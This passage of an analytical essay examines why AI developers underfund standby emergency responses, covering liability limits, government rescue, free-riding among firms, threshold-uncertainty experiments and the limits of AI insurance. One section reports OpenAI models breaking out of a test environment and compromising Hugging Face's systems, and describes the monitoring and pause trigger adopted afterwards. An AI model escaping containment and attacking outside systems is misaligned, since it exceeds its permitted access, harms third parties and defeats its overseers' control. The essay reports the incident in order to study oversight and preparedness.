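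The usual remedies are to make firms hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance. Both can shut out firms that are too poor to comply. Shavell (2005) found in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that compulsory insurance encourages care when insurers can observe how careful a firm is, and discourages it when they can't. According to Trout, theory favours insurance over asset requirements where firms control the size of the harm more than its likelihood. A standby response fits that description well.

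However, neither remedy works if the amounts are too small. If the developer with $20 billion of assets also has $20 billion of insurance, the developer and insurer together lose $40 billion whether the damage is $70 billion or $100 billion, so the insurer has no reason to insist on the response either. For disasters this large, someone would have to require the response directly or help to pay for it.

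### Counting on government help

Charity hazard means preparing or insuring less because one expects the government to help. It affects firms whether or not they could pay. A government can't credibly promise to stand aside in a catastrophe, and Trout points out that it could help in ways other than a bailout. Officials might contain the damage, support the victims, or give the developer favourable loans and contracts so that it recovers faster. Trout expects the hazard to grow as American administrations of both parties come to see the AI industry as vital to the economy and national security.

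On what Trout calls a cursory look, the companies responsible for the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010 seem to have received little lasting charity. The less obvious part of the problem is that they relied on the government's emergency services and funds during the crisis, even if they eventually paid the money back.

Requiring firms to reimburse the government for a response may not give them the right incentive. Suppose the developer in the example expects a public team to respond and then charge it the $1 billion call-out cost. At a 1% chance a year, the developer would pay an average of $10 million annually. Keeping its own team would cost $210 million a year, made up of $200 million for readiness and the same $10 million average call-out cost. Unless the government also charges for keeping the public team ready, the developer saves $200 million a year by leaving that expense to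 taxpayers.

An AI developer may have no public team to rely on, and the officials in the European exercises were themselves relying on the developer. A developer and a government could each assume the other will contain an emergency.

One objection is that a disaster might bring tough new regulation instead of generosity. Trout accepts this and considers the two outcomes mutually exclusive to some extent. The prospect of a backlash should make a developer less confident of a bailout, but it does less to discourage reliance on emergency crews, because a government can send them first and punish the company later.

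Firms can reasonably rely on a public service. A town is better off with one fire brigade than with a separate one at every factory, and the factories help to pay for it through their taxes. The arrangement fails when nobody has agreed to provide the service, or when the firms that create the danger don't pay their share. A developer's emergency plan can reveal such a failure. If the plan leaves containment to a public agency, that agency should have the staff and budget to do it. The remedy is to agree beforehand who will provide what and to charge firms every year for readiness they don't supply themselves. Setting the charge is hard. Trout notes that governments often charge nothing for this kind of protection, and that America's flood insurance programme has struggled to price it.

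### Misjudging rare disasters

A developer that has plenty of money and expects no help could still decide badly. Psychologists have found that people misjudge rare disasters. People may treat a very small chance as zero, or underrate a danger because no example comes to mind. Optimists may accept the average risk but believe their own is lower.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether people buy less insurance when a loss is unlikely. In laboratory studies published in 1977, Paul Slovic and colleagues found that people bought more insurance against likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. In 1993 Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey found that some people offered nothing to insure against very unlikely losses, while others offered far more than the average loss. Susan Laury, Melayne Morgan McInnes and Todd Swarthout (2009) tried to remove flaws in the earlier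 experiments and found the opposite of Slovic's result, with people buying more insurance when the loss was less likely. They suggested that something other than the low probability must explain why people underinsure against real catastrophes.

*Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) offers one explanation for why people don't insure against large losses. Finding out the true odds takes effort, and a homeowner who suspects they are tiny may reasonably not bother. This explanation is less convincing for an AI developer, which has experts on its staff and far more at stake.

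Most of these studies are about consumers, but Trout cites research on managers that finds the same biases inside firms. Older firms in industries that have already had catastrophes tend to manage these risks better. AI is a young industry with many startups and has not had an equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

The people who run these companies, however, are better described as optimistic about their own firms than as simply neglecting the risk. Friedman reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at between 10% and 25%. A founder can think that AI is very dangerous and that the danger comes mainly from less careful rivals. One sign of this optimism is that a developer accepts a high estimate for the industry but uses a much lower one for itself without giving a reason.

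Managers' careers create a similar problem even when nobody is biased. Trout quotes the sociologist John Downer, who observes that managers hold their posts for only a few years and answer to investors who watch quarterly earnings. In the example, a four-year term has a 96% chance of passing without an emergency. A manager who disbands the team saves the company $800 million over that time and will probably have left before an emergency occurs.

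Some remedies for misjudgment leave the decision with the firm. An outside panel can estimate the odds, and the firm can look at them over a longer period. A 1% yearly chance of an emergency amounts to a 22% chance of at least one over 25 years, which is harder to dismiss. For short-sighted managers, Trout favours insurance, since the premium puts part of a distant loss in this year's accounts. The case for overruling the firm is weaker here than for judgment-proofness, because regulators can also misjudge rare events and elected politicians also have short terms.

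### When waiting makes sense

Delay is sometimes the right choice, even for an owner who would bear all of the damage. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). If a firm can't recover its spending, doesn't know whether the investment will be useful, and can choose when to make it, then the chance to decide later has a monetary value, often called the option value of waiting. Investing now gives up that chance, so it can be a mistake to invest today even when the investment is worth more than it costs.

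To see how this works, change the example so that the response needs $2 billion at the start, for equipment nobody could resell, and costs nothing to keep ready for the rest of a ten-year period. Half of the experts think the emergency has a 2% yearly chance, and the other half think it can't happen. New evidence will settle the question in a year. Ignoring interest, there are two choices:

- **Build now.** The average chance is 1%, so the response is worth $290 million a year, or $2.9 billion over ten years. After the cost, the gain is $900 million.
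- **Wait a year.** If the emergency turns out to be impossible, the firm spends nothing. If the chance is 2%, the response is worth $580 million a year for the remaining nine years, which leaves $3.22 billion after the cost. The average of the two outcomes is a gain of $1.61 billion.

Waiting is better for society as a whole by $710 million, even though it leaves everyone unprotected for a year. A government that made the firm build at once would therefore be making a mistake.

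The result changes if the firm can pay year by year. If the response costs $200 million a year and the firm can cancel, starting now gains an average of $90 million in the first year. The firm can still stop if the evidence is reassuring, so waiting only loses that $90 million. Much of the cost of a standby response is salaries and retainers, which a firm can stop paying fairly quickly, so option value is often a weak reason to refuse. It is a better reason not to buy specialised tools that the next generation of models may make useless.

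Waiting also helps only if convincing evidence of danger arrives before the emergency. Even then, the firm has no protection until it has trained a team.

A firm that is really waiting for information should be able to say what the information is, roughly when it will arrive, and what result would make the firm go ahead. If the date keeps moving, the firm probably has another reason for delaying. If the firm does need the information, shorter contracts and building in stages work better than compulsion. A government could also pay for research that settles the question sooner.

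### Why managers resist fixed triggers

Some developers might pay for a response but not promise when they will use it. Mengesha argues that firms resist written triggers because these expose managers' trade-offs and limit their freedom to act, which they value under competitive pressure. Firms also have to work out the thresholds and keep collecting the data to apply them. Mengesha warns that without steady funding, the monitoring becomes occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

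The fear of false alarms is reasonable. Suppose each false alarm in the example leads to a full call-out costing $1 billion. One every 20 years would cost an average of $50 million a year, more than half of the response's $90 million net benefit. If false alarms came more often than about once every 11 years, a response that worked this way would no longer be worth keeping. Even an owner who bore all of the damage would want a better trigger or some room for judgment.

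Lawyers may also object to a published trigger. In many American courts, a plaintiff can use a company's breach of its own rules as evidence of negligence. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) also allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework. These rules are meant to hold companies to their promises, but they may also encourage companies to promise less or word their promises vaguely.

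Vagueness also has a benefit that goes only to the firm, which Mengesha notes is bargaining power with regulators and competitors. But a hospital that relies on the firm's model can't tell when the firm would withdraw it, so the hospital can't plan its own fallback properly. The firm has no reason to count this harm to the hospital, which makes this part of its reluctance a market failure.

Better-designed triggers can meet the reasonable objections. After an early warning, managers could be required only to assemble the team and tell a regulator. Shutting down a model would require stronger evidence. Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their planned responses to set scenarios. The public could see the scenarios, while the detailed plans might go only to the authority and others who needed them. Firms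 with good plans could get lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and could forfeit a bond if they failed to act when their trigger was met. Restricting access to the plans would make them less embarrassing for firms, but lawmakers would still have to decide whether plaintiffs could demand to see them.

### Finding out which reason is at work

Asking a firm why it won't pay may not settle the matter. A firm that expects taxpayers to rescue it will probably prefer to say that it is waiting for better evidence. It is more revealing to change the terms and see whether the answer changes:

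| Change to the terms | What it suggests if the firm now agrees | Case for intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The response is for a disaster the firm would survive | The firm was ignoring damage it could never pay for | Strong |
| The responsible agency confirms in writing that it has no team of its own | The firm was counting on public help | Strong |
| The firm has to use an outside panel's estimate of its risk | The firm was too optimistic about itself | Moderate; start with better information |
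| The firm can cancel after a year | The firm was reluctant to sink money into an uncertain need | Weak; change the contract |
| The first trigger only assembles the team, and the plan stays confidential | The firm feared false alarms, lawsuits or a loss of control | Depends on who bears the cost of the vagueness |

The answers are only suggestive, because a firm may have several reasons at once. For example, a developer that is both judgment-proof and worried about lawsuits might still refuse if only one thing changed.

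## Why firms together still pay too little

Much of the benefit of a standby response goes to a developer's rivals. A developer may therefore leave the response to someone else, even if it can pay for the damage it causes, expects no rescue and judges the odds well. If one company's model disabled a power grid, customers would probably become warier of every company's models, and new restrictions would probably apply to the whole industry. Trout compares such a disaster to the Three Mile Island accident and expects it to damage a reputation that all developers share.

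This makes readiness partly a public good, meaning that people can benefit from it without paying and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. A team that contains one developer's faulty model also protects the other developers' sales, whether or not they helped to fund the team. Readiness is only partly a public good because the team could refuse to help a non-paying firm with its own model, and it might not be able to handle two emergencies at once. Mengesha notes that the costs fall on the firms that slow down, restrict their products or invest in standby capacity, while many others share the benefits.

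Research into better responses has the same problem. Trout points out that safety research has large upfront costs and that much of its value spills over to other firms. A developer that worked out how to contain a runaway model would pay the full cost of developing a method its competitors could copy.

### Five developers and one response

Suppose the $200 million a year now pays for a team that can deal with a faulty model from any of five developers. Each developer would gain an average of $70 million a year from having the team available, after call-out costs. These figures are again invented. The five would gain $350 million between them, so the team is a good purchase for the industry even before anyone counts the benefit to the public. What each firm gains depends on how many of them split the bill equally:

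| Firms that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 million | −$130 million | $70 million |
| 2 | $100 million | −$30 million | $70 million |
| 3 | $66.7 million | $3.3 million | $70 million |
| 4 | $50 million | $20 million | $70 million |
| 5 | $40 million | $30 million | None left out |

No firm would buy the response alone. Three of the five could buy it together and each still gain slightly, but each firm would rather be one of the two that pay nothing. If three firms refuse to pay, hoping the others will, nobody gets the response.

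An agreement among all five firms would also tend to shrink. A firm that left would raise its gain from $30 million to $70 million, and the other four would still find the response worth buying. One of those four could then leave for the same reason. The departures should stop at three payers, because if one more firm left, the remaining two would each have to pay $100 million for a $70 million benefit, and they would close the team.

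Three payers have little room for disagreement, because their combined gains exceed the cost by only $10 million. If one of them valued the response at $55 million instead of $70 million, no way of dividing the cost would leave all three better off, and they would need a fourth firm.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

The example assumes that everyone knows $200 million is enough. Each of the three payers then has a good reason to keep paying, because the response would end without its share. Experiments suggest that this kind of cooperation depends heavily on knowing the amount required.

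*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested it with 400 students in groups of ten. The students were not told that the research was about climate change. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before deciding what to buy, the students announced a group target and a personal pledge, neither binding.

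An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the others bought their shares, a student who bought only the ten cheap chips would save €5, but the group would miss its target and the student would lose €15. It was therefore in each student's interest to cooperate if the others did.

In other versions of the game, a computerised spinning wheel set the loss (between €10 and €20), the number of chips required (between 100 and 200), or both, after the students had bought their chips. Ten groups played each version:

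| What the students knew when they bought | Average chips per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The number required and the size of the loss | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Only the number required | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Only the size of the loss | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Groups cooperated no less when they didn't know how bad the disaster would be, but cooperation broke down when they didn't know how many chips would prevent it. Of the 20 groups that didn't know the number of chips needed, 16 bought too few to have any chance of preventing the disaster, and the other four still faced at least an 80% risk of it.

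The incentives explain most of this. When the number of chips required could be anything from 100 to 200, each extra €1 chip within that range cut the risk by one percentage point. The buyer spent €1 to gain €0.20 (€0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the payment), while the group as a whole gained €2. Students who didn't know the number required pledged slightly more than those who did, but then bought about half of what they pledged.

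In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg then varied the amount of uncertainty by having 500 students play the same game with five different ranges. Their theory predicts that cooperation will fail once the range is wider than about 16 chips, because an extra chip is then worth less to its buyer than it costs. The results were close to this prediction. With a range of 145 to 155, four groups out of ten were certain to avoid the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140 to 160, every group failed.

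Trust fell as the range widened. When the number was known, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. The share fell to 80% for the narrowest range, 55% for the next and 18% for the widest. The second paper isn't a full replication, because its results for the known number and the widest range match those of the 2012 experiment and probably come from the same groups.

Mengesha applies experiments of this kind to AI safety and argues that developers will invest too little if they disagree about where the danger begins. Mengesha also lists uncertainty about a disaster's consequences as a cause of failure, but the 2012 results contradict that. Developers may be able to share the cost of preparing for an AI emergency without agreeing on how much damage it would do.

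The developers may need to agree on what an adequate response costs. Suppose the five developers know only that the team will work if its budget reaches some amount between $150 million and $250 million, all equally likely. Within that range, an extra $1 million raises the chance of success by one percentage point. This is worth $3.5 million to the five firms together but only $0.7 million to the one that pays, so no firm would pay the extra million. A firm would gain by paying it only if the range were narrower than $70 million. This is a reason to offer developers a specified team at a fixed price instead of asking for contributions to preparedness in general, and to test the team in drills.

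### How far the experiments apply to AI companies

The students in these games made one real decision and never had to face one another again. The leading developers are few, they deal with each other for years, and journalists and regulators watch them closely. If a firm fails to pay its share this year, its rivals could refuse to pay next year.

A later experiment comes closer to these conditions. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six played for ten rounds and saw what everyone paid in each round. Each player began with $40 and could contribute up to $4 a round. If the group's total fell short of the required amount, every member lost 90% of their remaining money.

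When the players knew that the group needed $120, 90% of groups reached it. When the amount could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30% of groups contributed $120, but groups still contributed $101 on average, compared with $119 when the amount was known. Repetition may have helped sustain cooperation, but the comparison with the earlier games can't isolate its effect because the payoffs also differed.

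Some groups learned halfway through that the amount was between $108 and $132. They paid significantly more in the remaining rounds, and 70% of them reached $120. With only ten groups in each version, the rise from 30% could be due to chance. A wider range of $84 to $156 had little effect. Research that improves developers' estimates of what a response needs might therefore rescue an underfunded arrangement, but only if the new estimates are fairly precise.

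The students in the game could see one another's payments, but outsiders can struggle to tell even whether a developer has a particular safety team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Developers can't respond to a rival's cut in readiness if they don't know about it. Independent checks could help, and so could having developers sign contracts, an option the students didn't have.

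Developers are also much less equal than the students were. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which a computer made three poor players pay the maximum for the first three rounds while three rich players paid nothing. Once the players could choose how much to pay, the rich ones still paid much less. Groups did far better when players could announce what they planned to give, because the rich ones could signal that they would make up the difference. An early public offer from the largest developers might have a similar effect.

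Two other differences make cooperation harder for developers. The students knew the exact odds, while developers disagree about them. A developer also often gains when another developer loses money, which was not true of the students.

### How competition raises the cost of readiness

Engineers on call for an emergency have less time to work on the next model, and computers held in reserve can't train it. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, where each firm cuts corners because it can't trust its rivals to hold back, even if they would all prefer to put safety first.

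In the five-firm example, suppose each developer that pays also loses $10 million a year in business to those that don't. Three payers would now lose $6.7 million each, so their arrangement would fail. Four could still gain $10 million each, but the fifth firm would gain $110 million, from its $70 million benefit and $40 million in business taken from the others. If all five paid, none would lose business, and each would keep its full $30 million gain. Competition therefore makes wide membership more important but also gives each firm a stronger reason to stay out.

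OpenAI gave some idea of the real cost in August 2026. Its models had broken out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the company had found that its upcoming model Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

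OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a standby response with a trigger, and OpenAI pays for it alone. The monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. That figure doesn't cover all of OpenAI's computing, so Constantin (2026) overstates it in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* by describing it as a fifth of the machine.

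OpenAI's spending shows that a developer can accept a substantial competitive disadvantage without waiting for its rivals. But it expanded its monitoring only after a model escaped. The monitoring had not covered that model because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The new measures also protect OpenAI's systems first, so the company keeps more of the benefit than it would from a team that served the whole industry.

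### Clauses that let a developer match its rivals

Some developers' safety policies explicitly account for competition. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Mengesha describes a similar provision in an earlier Anthropic proposal and objects that it relaxes commitments without limiting the harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the OpenAI clause drew criticism when it appeared.

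The framework was still in use in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August the company said it would revise the framework, so the clause may change.

Such a clause may be reasonable for restrictions on a developer's own product, but it suits standby responses badly. If a careless rival already offers a dangerous capability, withholding it may lose a developer customers without making anyone much safer. But a careless rival also makes an emergency more likely, and so makes a response that works on the rival's model more valuable. If the rival's release doubled the yearly chance of the emergency, the average benefit of the response would double too, so the release would not be a good reason for the developer to cut its emergency team.

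The clause shows that OpenAI expected competitive pressure, but the company doesn't necessarily give way to it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its testing of Astra and slowed development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over other safety problems.

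OpenAI nevertheless argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises its proposal that all developers show they have adequate safeguards before passing agreed limits. OpenAI says common rules would tell each firm what its rivals had to do. The company has an obvious interest in binding those rivals to measures it already takes. Still, a common rule on readiness would have the same effect as full membership in the five-firm example, where no firm loses business by paying.

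### What developers already fund together

A shared reputation also gives firms some reason to pay, especially the largest ones. If one of the five developers sold so much more than the others that the response was worth $210 million a year to it, it would buy the response alone and the other four would benefit for free. Reputation is a weaker motive for a firm that expects a rival's frightened customers to switch to its products after a disaster. Such a firm might pay for a team to protect its own model but not for one to rescue a competitor.

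OpenAI and other developers already work together to study how criminals could misuse their models for cyberattacks, through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that leading AI companies fund. This is useful preparation, and probably much cheaper than keeping engineers on call. It also does little to reduce a firm's ability to compete, which may be why rivals can agree on it.

Project Glasswing goes further, because it gives other organisations a tool they can use. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). Anthropic mainly contributed access to the model. The participating organisations had their own reason to do the work, since it protected their own systems.

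Finding a software flaw protects users only once someone repairs it, and much of that work falls to the software's maintainers. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The true share may be higher if some repairs are missing from the ledger, and maintainers may need more time to fix recently reported flaws. Even so, the gap suggests that paying to find flaws does not ensure that anyone has the staff to repair them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* lists underfunded maintenance among the cybersecurity problems that have persisted for decades.

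The missing repair work need not be very expensive. If each repair took 20 hours, an invented figure, the 4,866 outstanding flaws would take about 97,000 hours to fix, or roughly 54 engineers working for a year. At $300,000 each, the engineers would cost about $16 million, less than a tenth of the yearly readiness cost in the running example. But everyone who runs the software would share the benefit, so no single company has much reason to hire the engineers.

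## What private insurance can and cannot pay for

A cyber insurance policy pays for losses and gives the client access to specialists who can start work as soon as an attack is discovered, so it includes a small standby response. If AI insurance worked the same way, insurers might supply some of the readiness that developers underfund. The amount would depend mostly on how much of the damage insurers would otherwise have to cover.

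### How an insurer's response panel works

A company that discovers a breach calls its insurer's 24-hour hotline. The insurer connects it with a lawyer, known as a breach coach, from a pre-approved panel. The lawyer brings in forensic investigators, public relations advisers and other specialists. Their fees and terms are already settled, so nobody has to negotiate during a crisis. Product recall insurance works similarly. The insurer benefits too, because quick containment usually reduces the claim.

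*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers set up similar panels for AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human supervision. The lawyers and public relations advisers could work much as they do now, but the panels would also need engineers who can work out why an agent is leaking data or making unauthorised decisions, isolate it or return it to a safe earlier state, and install a fix.

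Few such teams exist yet, and Trout and colleagues call the capability "nascent". The response firms they name as insurers' current partners, such as CrowdStrike and LevelBlue, specialise in cyberattacks. Trout and colleagues expect those firms to expand into AI or new specialists to appear.

Even a good panel could act only on systems the client controls. For example, a hospital's panel could disconnect the hospital's agent, but only the developer can withdraw the model it runs on.

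Paying for readiness is also harder when emergencies are rare. Breaches are common enough to keep forensic firms in business, so an insurer can agree rates with them without paying them to wait. A team for an emergency expected once a century would not have that regular work, so someone would have to pay to keep it ready.

Insurers can also push clients to prepare at their own expense. Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, should ask for incident response plans and evidence that clients can roll back their systems. Clients with better safeguards would pay less. Cyber insurers already give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after safety inspections. Discounts like these could pay for drills or a few engineers at an ordinary company. But a developer would need to pay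 premiums of $800 million a year for a 25% discount to cover the $200 million readiness cost.

### Why the policy limit matters

Suppose a developer has insurance with a $300 million limit, and a prepared response would cut the damage from any emergency by 30%. Ignoring the cost of the response and any losses the developer has agreed to bear first, the insurer's saving depends on the size of the emergency:

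| Damage without the response | Damage with it | Total saving | Insurer's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $70 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| $300 million | $210 million | $90 million | $90 million |
| $400 million | $280 million | $120 million | $20 million |
| $100 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | Nothing |

In the $400 million emergency, most of the saving goes to the developer, which would otherwise have to pay the $100 million above the limit. Once the damage without a response exceeds about $429 million, the insurer pays its full $300 million whether or not there is a response. So the insurer has a financial reason to fund responses only to small emergencies. The policy limit creates the same judgment-proof problem as a firm's limited assets.

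Higher limits would help, but not enough. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer large companies billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if the industry cooperates. They expect private markets to provide limited cover for catastrophes up to $50 billion and almost none for larger ones. For the $100 billion disaster, the limit would have to exceed $70 billion before the response saved the insurer any money.

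An insurer with many clients has more at stake than the limit on any one policy. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours. The homeowner has no financial reason to protect them, but an insurer that covers the whole street does.

The same could be true of AI. Suppose an insurer has sold $10 million policies to 1,000 companies that all use the same model, and a fault in the model would cost each company at least that much. A response that spared 300 of them would save the insurer $3 billion. If the fault has a 1% chance of occurring each year, the expected saving is $30 million a year. That gives the insurer a good reason to contribute to a shared team, but it is far less than the team in the running example would cost.

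However, insurers have good reasons to avoid such a concentration of risk. Trout and colleagues advise them to exclude from ordinary policies any losses that originate in the underlying model, and perhaps to cover them through a separate pool. The exclusion would protect insurers from thousands of simultaneous claims, but it would also remove their main reason to help pay for withdrawing a faulty model.

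### The market in 2026

Most AI insurance in 2026 is unintended. Companies bought general liability, professional liability and cyber policies that don't mention AI, and these policies cover many AI losses because no clause excludes them. Trout and colleagues report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such policies in March 2026.

Insurers are now trying to get out of this position. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year, and state regulators approved over 80% of the requests, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. An approved exclusion lets an insurer remove AI cover at the next renewal,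 so these numbers don't show how many companies have already lost it. A company that loses it would probably also lose the panel's help with AI incidents.

Some specialist insurers are instead adding cover for AI. CSIS reports that CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and that Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool after evaluating the tool. But specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per client. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) adds that most of these policies are fairly narrow and that older types of insurance may already have covered many of the same risks.

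Developers have more cover than that, but still little relative to the claims they face. CSIS puts OpenAI's reported insurance at roughly $300 million, the limit used in the example above, but a person familiar with the policy told the Financial Times that the true figure was much lower. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. That settlement was five times OpenAI's reported cover, even though copyright disputes are a fairly ordinary legal risk.

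Anthropic similarly warned prospective shareholders in its October 2026 prospectus that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). A single insurer or even the whole industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). The warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, because companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus. It is better evidence that Anthropic's insurance may fall short, because the company knows what cover it has managed to buy.

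### Three reasons AI is hard to insure

Insurers have judged new risks against the nine criteria of the Berliner framework for over four decades. According to CSIS's summary of a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurers' research body, generative AI fails three of these criteria outright and has trouble with most of the others. The three it fails are the maximum possible loss, the frequency of losses, and how much the insurer can find out about its clients.

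**Maximum possible loss.** An insurer has to be able to pay claims in the worst case, and it normally relies on its clients' losses being independent. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies with $10 million policies, if each has a 1% chance of a total loss in any year, claims average $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, claims exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years, so the insurer needs only a modest reserve. If a single faulty model would hit all the clients at once, the average is the same, but the insurer owes $10 billion once a century.

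This makes the insurance much more expensive. If investors want 5% a year for putting $10 billion at risk, the insurer has to charge $500 million on top of the $100 million of average claims. Many clients would refuse to pay six times their average loss. AI has this problem because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply over 80% of the market for models sold to businesses, according to Trout and colleagues.

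**Loss frequency.** Insurers usually estimate future claims from past ones, and AI changes too quickly for that to work well. In April 2026, Tracey-Lee Kus of the insurance broker Aon said that cyber insurers set prices from historical claims and work in 12-month cycles, according to Insurance Times. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete without help doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy.

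One proposal is to replace some of the missing loss history with tests. Experts would attack a system to find out how badly it can fail, and run it on typical tasks to find out how often it fails. This should work fairly well for an agent that sometimes issues wrong refunds, because testers can run it thousands of times. It is less useful for an emergency that might happen once a century, in circumstances the testers may not have thought of.

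Insurers often can't tell which models a client uses, what it uses them for, or whether its safeguards exist. This encourages moral hazard and leads to adverse selection, in which careful companies find the price too high and the riskiest buy the most cover. Underwriters may not realise how little they know. In one survey cited by Trout and colleagues, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their clients managed AI risks adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

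CSIS considers the lack of information the most fundamental failure and wants governments to license independent organisations to verify clients' claims. This seems right for everyday AI losses, but the size of the maximum loss is a greater obstacle to insuring a developer's largest risks. Even an insurer that knew everything about a developer could not pay for a $100 billion disaster, and CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for losses on that scale.

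Legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the industry's fears that AI is uninsurable are exaggerated, and history gives this view some support. Cyber insurance looked difficult for similar reasons and grew into a profitable business, although CSIS says this took about 20 years. Nuclear insurers had very little data in the 1970s, yet they estimated that a serious accident would occur about once in 400 years of operating a reactor. Trout reports that this was roughly right, while a government study at the time estimated once in 20,000 years.

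These examples show that insurers can learn to price an unfamiliar risk, so calling AI "uninsurable" is too broad. Private insurers can probably learn to cover agents that lose data or give bad financial advice. But even if they can price the disasters that would justify a $200 million response, they may not be able to pay for the losses.

### Whether insurers make their clients safer

Even if insurers don't pay for a response, they could still help by making developers more careful. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff argue from the record of cyber insurance that liability insurers are unlikely to set prices in ways that lead AI companies to reduce their risks. Trout disagrees, but accepts that insurers often fail at this.

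One of those failures involves the response panel. Trout acknowledges that the lawyers cyber insurers provide have sometimes stopped forensic firms from sharing their findings with the client, because written findings could become evidence of negligence. This reduces the legal risk, but the client may never learn how the attackers got in. An AI panel run this way might contain an emergency but leave the developer no better prepared for the next one. Trout thinks only policy can fix this, by requiring companies to disclose incidents and clarifying who is liable.

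Cyber insurers' results seem more encouraging at first. An insurer's loss ratio is the share of premiums it spends on claims. Trout and colleagues compared the quarter of large American cyber insurers with the lowest loss ratios to the quarter with the highest. The gap grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged. They conclude that choosing clients carefully, requiring security measures and giving advice helped the better insurers.

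This is weak evidence that insurers prevent harm. The data cover the 20 largest insurance groups, so each quartile contains only five. Because the comparison sorts insurers by their results, a gap would appear even if they differed only in luck, and a year with more attacks would tend to widen it. An insurer can also lower its loss ratio by turning away risky clients, who then suffer the same attacks without insurance. The evidence would be stronger if the same insurers did well year after year. There is some sign of this, since specialist insurers known for helping clients with security, such as Beazley, report similarly low ratios.

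A survey of German businesses comes closer to measuring harm. Cyber losses at insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. But the companies that bought insurance may have been the ones already improving their security.

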